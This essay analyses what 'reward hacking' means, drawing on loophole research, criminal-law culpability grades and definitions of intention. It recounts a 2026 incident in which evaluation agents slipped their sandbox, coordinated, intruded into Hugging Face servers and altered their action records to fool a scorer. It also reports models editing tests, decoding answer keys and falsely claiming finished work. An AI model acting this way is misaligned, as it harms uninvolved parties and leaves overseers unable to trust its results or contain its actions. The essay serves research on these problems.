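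Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a relatively harmless motive that would account for any reward hacking, so that training strengthens this motive instead of something worse. Developers could then satisfy the motive when people use the model, leaving it with less reason to cheat. The proposal still relies on the model having good motives left once this one is satisfied. Jose and Stastny's results suggest a further difficulty, because a model can appear to accept a new view of reward hacking while still learning from the old one.

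### Telling the model

Unlike other remedies, instructions work only on systems that can understand them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two kinds. In the three settings with impossible tasks, they told models they could skip or give up on a task they couldn't do. This greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but the other models cheated as much as before or slightly more. In the data-entry setting, instructions brought the cheating rate below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent.

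They also told models not to use the particular exploit each setting measured. Cheating fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It almost disappeared in the sales setting but decreased less in the programming ones. The researchers caution that developers often couldn't give such specific instructions because they won't know which exploits are available.

Telling a finished model not to cheat usually helps, or at worst has little effect, in contrast to MacDiarmid and colleagues' result. During training, the same instruction can make matters worse if the environment still rewards cheating, because the model is then also rewarded for disobeying. A developer who forbids cheating during training therefore has to catch enough violations that following the ban earns more reward than breaking it.

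## Is knowing exploitation a different kind of wrong?

The training experiments give developers a practical reason to separate forbidden exploits from permitted ones, since rewarding one kind can leave a model with different habits from rewarding the other. People make a similar distinction about one another for moral reasons. You lose the same work whether a colleague deletes your file by accident or because she wants your project to fail. After an accident you will want an apology and perhaps better backups, but if she meant it, you will also wonder what else she has done.

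A person's state of mind matters partly because it helps predict what they will do next. Backups protect you against a colleague who carelessly deletes files, but a hostile colleague may delete the backups too. State of mind also matters for fairness, because someone who couldn't have known about a harm had no real chance to avoid it.

### Four grades for one altered test

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines four grades of culpability. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wrote these definitions mainly for legislatures, which they wanted to stop using words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly".

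Suppose a user asks a programmer to fix a bug. The programmer instead changes the test that exposed it, so the program passes and the user believes that the bug is gone. The grades for misleading the user would be roughly these, from most to least culpable:

| Grade | What the Code requires, in short | The programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious aim to cause the result | Wants the user to think that the program works |
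| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | Wants only to finish by Friday, but is sure that the change will mislead the user |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects that the test was right and changes it without checking |
| Negligence | Failure to notice such a risk when one should | Never considers that the test might be right, though any competent programmer would |

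The two lower grades also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary mistake doesn't qualify. If the programmer had good reason to think that the test was wrong and that the user would want it changed, none of the grades applies.

The Code applies these grades to each part of an offence separately. A programmer can change a test on purpose while being merely negligent about whether the user would mind. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for instance, edited the scikit-learn test on purpose, but the comment it left makes it unlikely that it aimed to mislead anyone. "Knowing exploitation" concerns only one of these parts, whether the system represented the act as unwanted.

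Sorting exploits into knowing and unaware leaves out two cases in between. AISI found cases where a model's chain of thought included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action. A person who did that without settling the question would be reckless. If the person thought the action was very probably cheating, the Model Penal Code would count this as knowledge, because awareness of a high probability is enough unless the person actually believes the opposite.

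OpenAI's remark that a well-aligned model "should just know" that certain actions are inappropriate is closer to a negligence standard. The Code's benchmark for people is a reasonable person in the same situation, but language models have no agreed equivalent. The people who did METR's tasks might serve as a benchmark, since they almost never cheated the way the models did. However, they could draw on experience of jobs and employers that no model has had.

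### Toys on the bed

A person who understands a request can also pretend not to. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) describes a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The girl piles her toys on the bed, which lets her go on playing. Bridgers and colleagues propose that people look for loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's and refusing outright would be too risky.

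The first study surveyed 260 parents about 425 children. According to the parents, 60 percent of the children exploited loopholes or had done so in the past, typically starting at five or six and tapering off at nine or ten. In a second study, 55 adults read short stories in which a parent makes a request and the child complies, refuses or finds a loophole. In one loophole, a child told to put down a tablet puts it on the table and keeps looking at it. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected a loophole to bring 0.65 points less trouble than refusal. They also expected the parent to find the loophole funnier.

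Children come to see the difference too. In a later study that BOLD describes, 108 children aged four to nine judged similar stories. In one, a boy hears that it's time to get in the tub and climbs into the empty tub with his toys. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* reports that four-year-olds expected a loophole to cause as much trouble as ignoring the parent, while children from five to eight expected less.

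Bridgers and colleagues compared loopholes with refusal and obedience, but they didn't test honest misunderstanding, and the stories left the child's intentions open. Some children raised the possibility of misunderstanding themselves. In one story, a boy was told to stop playing on his Xbox and picked up a PlayStation. A nine-year-old thought the boy might deserve no trouble if he was confused, and a little if he knew what his parent meant. A few parents reported that their children used loopholes at age two, but the researchers think these were more likely misunderstandings. An observer who sees only the act can't always tell a misunderstanding from a loophole, even with a child they know well.

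Using a loophole does not always make an offence seem less serious. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults stories about other adults. In an ordinary story, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he bounces his basketball in the living room. In a moral story, Finn steals a package from a neighbour's porch, and a friend tells him to put it back. Finn puts it back, then takes a different package. In the ordinary stories, people expected a loophole to bring 1.1 points less trouble than refusal, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the moral stories, the gap was 0.25 points, which was too small to distinguish from no difference.

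The researchers then asked 150 other people which response would bring more trouble. Their regression implies that people picked the loophole about 15 percent of the time in ordinary stories and 32 percent in moral ones. So most people still thought refusal was worse, but the loophole was less of an excuse in moral stories. Parece and colleagues don't know why. Being able to claim confusion doesn't seem to explain it, because nobody would believe Omar either.

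People also separate breaking a rule from deserving blame. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) argues that when lay people judge culpability, they rely more on the spirit of a law than on its letter. Breaking the letter is neither necessary nor sufficient for being culpable. Specification gaming could therefore be wrong even though, by definition, it satisfies the specification.

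These distinctions separate cases that people now group under "reward hacking". Harry's model, which deleted tests after he had written "Don't cheat", did something like open refusal. The model in CheatBench that reads an answer file nobody has mentioned is closer to exploiting a loophole, if it understood the purpose of the task. The robot arm that flipped its Lego block did neither, and it didn't misunderstand a request either, because nobody had made one that it could understand.

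In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues took the same view of machines in general, writing that machines no more willfully misunderstand goals than a bridge is lazy when it falls down. That was a fair description of the examples they cited, which came from Krakovna's list and from digital evolution. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) applied their account to language models, using 36 of the group's stories and new scenarios. In one scenario, a model takes "some" to mean one when the user probably meant more.

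By that account, exploiting a loophole requires representing your own goal, inferring the other person's, seeing that they conflict, and noticing that the request is ambiguous. The 2025 experiments found that models do exploit loopholes to their own advantage, which was interpreted as indirect evidence that they had recognised the ambiguity. The comparison with a falling bridge no longer fits, because a bridge doesn't respond to what a request might mean. But the models' understanding is inferred from their behaviour, and behaviour can look clever for other reasons, as it did in Ofria's digital organisms.

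### Can a model deserve blame?

Even if a model recognises that a request has two meanings, it may not be the kind of thing that can do wrong. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues for a strong version of this view, that language models have no goals, intentions or values and only generate text by statistical processes. It holds that responsibility exists among people, so alignment means constraining how models produce text and how people receive it. It warns that researchers who start by attributing intentions to machines will look for solutions inside the machine and neglect the institutions that keep people accountable. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr has a similar worry in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*. He regards AI as a tool built by people with clear interests, and thinks humanising it helps them dodge responsibility.

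The claim that models have no goals because they are statistical is not very convincing on its own, because a complete description of a person's neurons wouldn't mention goals either. But the moral conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. When we blame people, we expect them to answer for what they did and perhaps to make amends, and we may think they deserve a penalty. A model can produce an apology, but it's unclear what penalty it could deserve, or whether the next conversation involves the same offender.

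A model could therefore represent a user's wishes in detail without being a moral agent. Similarly, a four-year-old may know that she is disobeying, and her parents may respond to that, but people don't hold her responsible as they would an adult.

If this is right, "cheating" can describe the act alone, as it does in NIST's definition. Criminal law does something similar with offences of absolute liability, for which the Code drops its state-of-mind requirements. But most readers will take "cheating" to mean more than the act, so someone who holds this view would do better to write that the model read the answers, or that the run broke the evaluator's rules.

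### Intention without consciousness

We can also judge a system's conduct without deciding whether it is conscious or deserves anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the reasons for which a system acts. An agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for it if that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

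The formal version uses expected utility, E[U], where U measures how well things go by the agent's own standard. An agent following policy π intends an outcome Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which, in simplified notation:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

A further condition requires Y to include nothing that the comparison doesn't need, which keeps irrelevant outcomes out.

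Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding model's utility is 10 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Changing the test always works, so its expected utility is 10. An honest repair passes one time in five, so its expected utility is 2. If the tests were guaranteed to pass whatever the model did, the honest repair's expected utility would also be 10, which means that the model changed the test in order to pass. If the user were instead guaranteed to be misled, the honest repair's expected utility would still be 2, so by this definition the model did not intend to mislead anybody.

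Ward and colleagues accept that consequence. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By their definition, he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would have wanted the fire even if the car had been certain to burn anyway. They call this direct intent, and it corresponds to purpose in the *Model Penal Code*, under which Bob destroyed the car knowingly but not purposely.

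The definition can show that an exploit had a purpose without showing that the system knew the exploit was unwanted. A model that changes a test against a user's wishes is probably not trying to thwart the user. The violation is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. A functional test for knowledge would need further evidence, such as signs that the system planned around the side effect. If Bob had moved his own car before lighting the fire, we could infer that he expected the fire to spread. A model that left only its forbidden edits out of a report could provide similar evidence.

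Ward and colleagues also offer a test of intention that relies only on behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system then acts differently. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to a coin. One program had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. A program that had trained with coins in many places did change its route.

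They tried the same thing on GPT-4, after telling it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other interpretations. GPT-4 may have recognised what the instructions were for only when the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

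The same problem would affect a test of coding models. Researchers could tell a model that the tests already pass but the bug remains, and see whether it still tries to fix the bug. But telling it this might also change how it interprets what the user wants.

The test is also very permissive. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that any system that adapts its behaviour when its environment changes may count as having intentions. A thermostat that stops heating a warm room would seem to qualify, even though people don't consider thermostats blameworthy. They think intentions are more fittingly ascribed to a system the more closely it resembles a rational agent.

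A defender of functional grading could cite corporations as a precedent. The Code's definition of "person" includes them where relevant, and a corporation presumably has no consciousness of its own. The precedent is only partial, because a corporation acts through employees who have minds.

Under this approach, a writer can say that a model changed the test "in order to pass" when experiments support it. Saying that the model did so "in order to deceive the user" requires separate evidence.

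### What the developer could foresee

The four grades apply more naturally to the people who build a model. In 2016 Clark and Amodei could reasonably assume that the boat program's score would reflect its progress in the race, and it would be harsh to call their mistake negligent. A developer who makes a similar assumption today has less excuse, because a decade of published examples shows how such assumptions fail. Developers can predict that a capable model trained against automatic tests will find some exploits, even if they can't predict every one.

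Developers now also measure how often their models do this. If customers ran 1,000 tasks at the lower rate that METR measured for o3, 0.7 percent, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one exploit would be:

1 − 0.993^1000 ≈ 0.999

A developer who releases a model after seeing such a figure can be practically certain that somebody will receive work produced by an exploit, even though any particular customer is very unlikely to. This doesn't by itself make the release wrong. A hospital that performs thousands of operations also knows that some will go badly. Whether the risk is justified depends on how much harm an exploit can do, what precautions the developer took and whether customers could check the work.

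If knowledge makes a developer more culpable, a developer could seem better off not looking for problems. The lower grades of culpability partly address this. A company that doesn't test its models may be negligent, because it should have known about the risk, and one that suspects a problem but avoids finding out may be reckless. Anthropic has found faults in its training environments, and it is more culpable if it leaves them in place. But it would be perverse to judge Anthropic more harshly than a competitor that never checked, just because Anthropic looked.

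Other people can share the blame, such as a user who lets a model edit the tests and tells it only to get them to pass, or an examiner who sets a task with no honest solution. These comparisons are moral, since the Code concerns crimes and a misleading bug fix isn't normally a crime.

A model's knowledge that it is exploiting a flaw is a poor excuse for its developer. Between people, knowledge can shift the blame. If you leave your car on a hill with the handbrake off and it rolls into a fence, the damage is your fault. If you leave the keys in it and somebody steals it, you were careless, but most of the blame belongs to the thief. An unaware exploit resembles the rolling car, and a knowing exploit is more like the theft. But the developer also chose the training that made the model willing to override instructions. If anything, the model's knowledge adds a second fault, in its dispositions,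 to the one in the test.

On this view, descriptions of the behavior should mention the developer. "The model gamed its specification" suggests that somebody wrote a bad specification, but doesn't identify who. "The model cheated" suggests that the specification was fine and the system is at fault. "The developer released a model that it knew sometimes changed tests" identifies a person or company that could have acted differently. That accusation is much more specific, and outsiders will often lack the evidence to make it.

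### Does the wording move the blame?

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that describing AI systems as if they could "lie" or "scheme" can blur responsibility when such language enters policy. This is plausible, because small changes in grammar affect how people judge accidents. In earlier research, readers assigned more blame and financial liability to a Mrs. Smith when told that she "toppled the candle" than when told that "the candle toppled".

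*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested something similar for AI. The 122 students in its final sample read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the model "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version described the model as a tool the company had created. Students then rated how responsible the model, the company and the patients were, on a scale from 1 to 100.

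| Average responsibility | Model described as an agent | Model described as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages hardly differ, and the company's average moved slightly in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. They argue that averages are a poor summary because the ratings clustered at a few values, such as 0, 50 and 100. In their regressions, however, students with little experience of AI held the model more responsible when the text described it as an agent, while more experienced students did not. The agent wording also reduced the responsibility assigned to the company in the regressions, by an amount that again depended on experience.

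These results are fragile because they appear only after controlling for experience. Also, only the agent version calls the advice an "error", which could affect ratings regardless of the sentence's grammatical subject.

Other studies vary how human the AI seems, or ask people how human they think it is. MIT Sloan's *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020) reports research by Ziv Epstein and David Rand on art made with AI, which found that the more people humanised the AI, the more responsibility they gave it. But people don't need to see a system as human to hold it responsible. *Held responsible, yet mere tools* (Dolan, 2023) describes a study of driving assistants in which participants tended to attribute responsibility to the AI while still regarding it as a tool.

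People can blame a model more without blaming its maker less. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises Joo's experiments on AI systems that seemed to have humanlike minds. Participants tended to give the company less blame when they had to divide it between the parties, but they did not criticise the company less when they rated each party separately. A court that has to apportion damages might therefore be more likely to shift blame away from the company than a reader who is free to blame everybody.

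None of these experiments compares "gaming a specification" with "cheating", so it is still a guess that this choice of words shifts responsibility. Parece and colleagues' results suggest one way it might. They used cheating as one of the themes for their moral stories, and people gave loopholes much less credit in those stories than in ordinary ones. Calling an exploit "cheating" might therefore remove the leniency people show towards a clever technicality.

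Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the same record of a model changing a test, calling it "specification gaming" for some and "cheating" for others, and varying whether the user had forbidden the change. Half the participants should divide a fixed amount of blame among the model, the developer and the user, and half should rate each party's blame separately, because Joo's results differed between these two methods.

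## How was the term used for the agent incidents of 2026?

Nobody has yet run that experiment on wording, but in the summer of 2026 companies, investigators and journalists described the same event in most of the competing ways.

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each exercise, an agent (a model that can run commands on a computer for long periods) must use one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without the internet, but many got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

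### From intruder to cheat

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were involved. The disclosure uses the ordinary vocabulary of computer crime (intrusion, attacker, adversary) and doesn't mention tests or rewards. The company had already reported the incident to law enforcement.

By 27 July, Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and could suggest a motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the intrusion was "from the agent's point of view, an attempt to cheat the evaluation". On this account, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went there to steal them. Hugging Face still called the incident an intrusion. It also became more cautious about what the agents had found. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face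 Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that a later edit replaced stronger wording about an answer key with a statement about apparent connections.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes the event in different terms in its security and alignment chapters. The security chapter calls it the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The alignment chapter begins with a section on reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations, and says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The chapter defines reward hacking as finding an unintended route to an outcome that earns reward, without doing the task the way the evaluation was meant to measure. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), illustrates the idea with the CoastRunners boat.

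The two chapters are compatible, since the security chapter covers what the agents did to other people's computers and the alignment chapter covers why. But someone who read only the alignment chapter might conclude that a familiar problem had come back, whereas the security chapter reports that something had happened for the first time.

Outsiders usually lack evidence for the narrow sense of the term, but OpenAI had it. It searched the training records of the models involved and found exploits that had earned reward. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. After briefly asking itself whether this was allowed, it found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a high reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed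 the time and received reward. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

OpenAI says that this reinforcement may have contributed to the behaviour in July. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because a rising rate during training doesn't show what caused a particular act later. OpenAI also names persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals as contributing patterns.

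### A reward hack without a reward

OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

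The investigators' account of the motive differs from Hugging Face's. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. So they thought they needed to make a flag look honestly earned, and hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

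An AI model sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
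| To reset the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The model labelled the scorer as the main reason for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and they add that the two motives were often hard to separate. The difference does not matter much for what to call the attack, because both motives concern passing the test.

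However, the agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. OpenAI says the extra work did not improve their scores.

The attack therefore doesn't strictly meet OpenAI's own definition, which requires an outcome that earns reward, or the condition set by Skalse and colleagues, that the exploit must raise the proxy. One could call it an *attempted* reward hack, as METR in effect did when it counted o3's search for a nonexistent answer file. But an attempt depends on what the system was trying to do, which was not part of the early definitions. If the boat had circled the lagoon without scoring, people would have said it was steering badly, not that it had attempted a reward hack.

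### Did the agents know?

Forlini (2026) covered the incident for Fortune on 29 July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. One heading reads "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The main support for this claim was a remark by Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He had noticed that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

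Carreira's remark is about the agent's goal, which doesn't settle whether the agent knew its actions were unauthorized. The transcripts, released a month later, contradict the heading. In ExploitGym, the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

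This fits the definition of knowing exploitation better than almost any earlier case. There is some evidence that the agents' judgements affected their conduct. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed on the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the plan after a third agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. But such judgements rarely limited what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Only three to six agents in the whole set of transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

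The investigators checked for awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, and most of the reading was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they worry that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and may have described the agents too charitably.

### Nuisance, laziness, warning shot

In early August, MIT Technology Review explained the attack to general readers as a case of reward hacking, and gave CoastRunners as a famous early example. It said that researchers used to discuss reward hacking almost exclusively in connection with reinforcement learning, but that reasoning models had made possible a newer variety that depends less on the details of training. A reasoning model could devise a way to cheat that had never earned it a reward, as a student with weak morals might if they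 badly wanted an A.

The same article quotes Ariana Azarbal, by then a research fellow at Anthropic, as saying, "This seems like a nuisance rather than an existential threat". She was speaking before OpenAI and the investigators published their reports, and the article presents her remark as being about reward hacking at present, not just the break-in. She described a more serious danger in having AI agents do safety research, as many researchers hope to do, because an agent prone to reward hacking might produce a paper that looks convincing without doing the work.

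One of the outside investigators took a more serious view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI also called it a warning shot. This is compatible with Azarbal's remark about how much trouble such behaviour causes now, because a warning shot does little damage. The investigator was judging what the attack showed agents can do.

The term "laziness" is harder to defend. In the Fortune article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) wrote about agents that cut corners. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, was asked to review 80 files and reported that it had finished when it had opened only 11. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that reward hacking is "a sort of 'laziness'" in which models take the path of least resistance. Nolan described the Hugging Face attack as a more extreme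 version of the same behaviour.

Calling the agents lazy fits the unopened files, but the agents also worked for days and took thousands of steps, most of which failed. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board, and it lists persistence among the causes. Lazy agents would have submitted the flags they already had. Bengio was commenting on models in general, so the mismatch comes from applying his comment to this case.

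### MIRI's survey

In September, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a survey of the subject, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). The survey defines reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour. It traces a progression from "straightforward exploits, to deliberate cheating, to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks", and calls all three reward hacking.

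Systems with no representation of what people wanted are at one end of the range. Researchers trained a program to recognise pneumonia in X-rays, but it learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. The program learned from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, so Rogero concludes that reward hacking can occur wherever one measure stands in for another. In a stranger case, OpenAI's chatbots kept mentioning goblins because a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers that included such creatures.

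Rogero writes that many cases in 2026 look "deliberate and premeditated". Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking a benchmark called BrowseComp and tried to decode the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. Cursor, which makes coding software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out.

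Some of this evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. A model that retrieves a known fix does so deliberately, but it may not have thought this was forbidden. Rogero also cites Thaman's benchmark, where the models' written rationales suggested that they often saw exploits as legitimate problem-solving. This is evidence against knowing exploitation, although the models may well have planned the exploits.

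Rogero also argues that when developers block an easier way to cheat, agents often escalate from looking up answers online to searching for the test's source code, and eventually to attacking other companies' systems. His examples come from different models on different tests, so they show that agents have used each method, but not that one agent would move through them in order. The Hugging Face agents come closest to doing so, since they kept searching for a more elaborate cheat after deciding that the simple one would fail.

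A broad term suits Rogero because he wants to show that a problem people noticed in toy systems has grown along with the systems' abilities, and separate names would make that harder to see. When he needs to mark a difference, he adds an adjective, as Kitsik says speakers can. But "deliberate" describes only how an agent went about its exploit, not whom the exploit affected.

### The company that set no test

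Every definition of reward hacking involves comparing what a system did with what its designer or user wanted. Here the designer or user was OpenAI, which wanted an accurate measurement and didn't get one. Hugging Face had not designed the test, asked for anything or agreed to take part. Calling the incident reward hacking therefore leaves out what was done to Hugging Face, just as saying that a student cheated would leave out that she broke into a stranger's house to look for the exam answers.

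MIT Technology Review wrote that the models didn't seem to have caused any real harm apart from damage to OpenAI's reputation. But Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and its staff worked around the clock. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The only customer content it found the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

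In "reward hacking", the word "hacking" refers to the reward. Using the term for an actual computer intrusion makes it easy to miss that two kinds of hacking are involved and that only the intrusion is potentially a crime. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main American law against computer intrusion. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. One of his readers replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the case looked more like recklessness.

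That question concerns OpenAI's conduct, which the term "reward hacking" barely describes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the company's failures first. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the event an "accidental cyberattack" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The phrase is fair to OpenAI, which didn't intend the attack, but "accidental" poorly describes the actions of the agents, which spent days on it.

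The label also doesn't cover the agents' cooperation. Some agents gave up their chance of passing to get information for the others. One agent with little time left volunteered for an experiment that might permanently crash its machine. It announced the attempt and never reported back, and the others warned one another not to repeat it. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to volunteer unless it thought it could no longer pass, as some volunteers did.

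A defender of the term could answer that nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so a sacrifice might raise the model's average score. Suppose that 100 copies each have a 10 percent chance of passing, which gives 10 expected passes. If one copy gives up its chance and thereby raises the others' to 20 percent, the expected number of passes is:

99 × 0.20 = 19.8

A policy of self-sacrifice could then score higher than a selfish one. But training that rewards each copy for its own result would tend to discourage the sacrifice, so a flawed reward of that kind wouldn't explain the behaviour. OpenAI suggests that its models had learned to work in teams from training in which it gave them a tool for doing so, and that they carried this habit over to tasks where they should have worked alone.

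Some agents eventually stopped working on the test. They collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group, and one wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Trying to score well may explain how this activity began, but that explanation becomes less convincing the further the agents moved from their exercises.

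### What readers might assume instead

Without an account of motive, readers could easily misread the attack. When Hugging Face described an adversary that nobody could identify, a reader would naturally have imagined criminals or a hostile state. Even after OpenAI came forward, a reader who knew only that its models had escaped and attacked another company might have supposed that they wanted freedom, revenge or power. Hugging Face's chief executive felt it necessary to say he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

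The evidence fits a motive tied to the test much better than malice. The agents sought out material related to ExploitGym and did little with other customers' data. They also tampered with records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. They rarely reasoned about how to hide from people. They also seemed to think the scorer wouldn't look at their chains of thought, so they had little reason to disguise their cheating from it there.

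The strongest evidence comes from which exercises the agents were stuck on. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these accounted for 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Comparing the rates for unsolved and solved exercises gives:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

So an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents intent on sabotage would have had no reason to follow that pattern. Developers can start by examining exercises that can't be solved and agents that have no acceptable way to give up. The pattern doesn't prove that a flawed reward caused the attack, because persistence learned from a sound reward could have had the same effect.

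Naming the motive also separates this attack from others with a similar outcome. MIT Technology Review distinguished it from the incidents Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, in which Anthropic had accidentally given its agents internet access and they had not deliberately broken out. If reporters called all of these "AI cyberattacks", readers might expect one remedy to work for all of them. Better network settings could prevent an accident like Anthropic's, but they would not change what OpenAI's agents were willing to do to pass a test.

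## Is it one continuum or several kinds of failure?

Rogero's survey for MIRI puts the attack on Hugging Face in the same progression as a program that misread X-rays. In each case in the survey, a system scored well on a proxy, or tried to, and somebody didn't get what they wanted. Defenders of the broad use of "reward hacking" think this makes the cases one phenomenon that grows as systems become more capable, while critics think the similarity is only superficial.

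### The argument for a continuum

Some of the people who collected the early examples have since argued for continuity. Victoria Krakovna, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to write *AI Finds A Way*, which brings together 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. They range from evolved circuits and game-playing programs to language models. *AI Finds A Way* connects them by arguing that optimisation is "agnostic to human intent". A search guided by a score keeps whatever scores highest, whether that is an insight or a loophole.

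If that is right, different methods should find similar exploits, and they do. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that flipped over and travelled without using its feet. Years later, other researchers trained a simulated humanoid by a different method and removed the rule that ended an attempt when the robot fell. The humanoid immediately dropped to the ground and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet off the floor almost the whole time.

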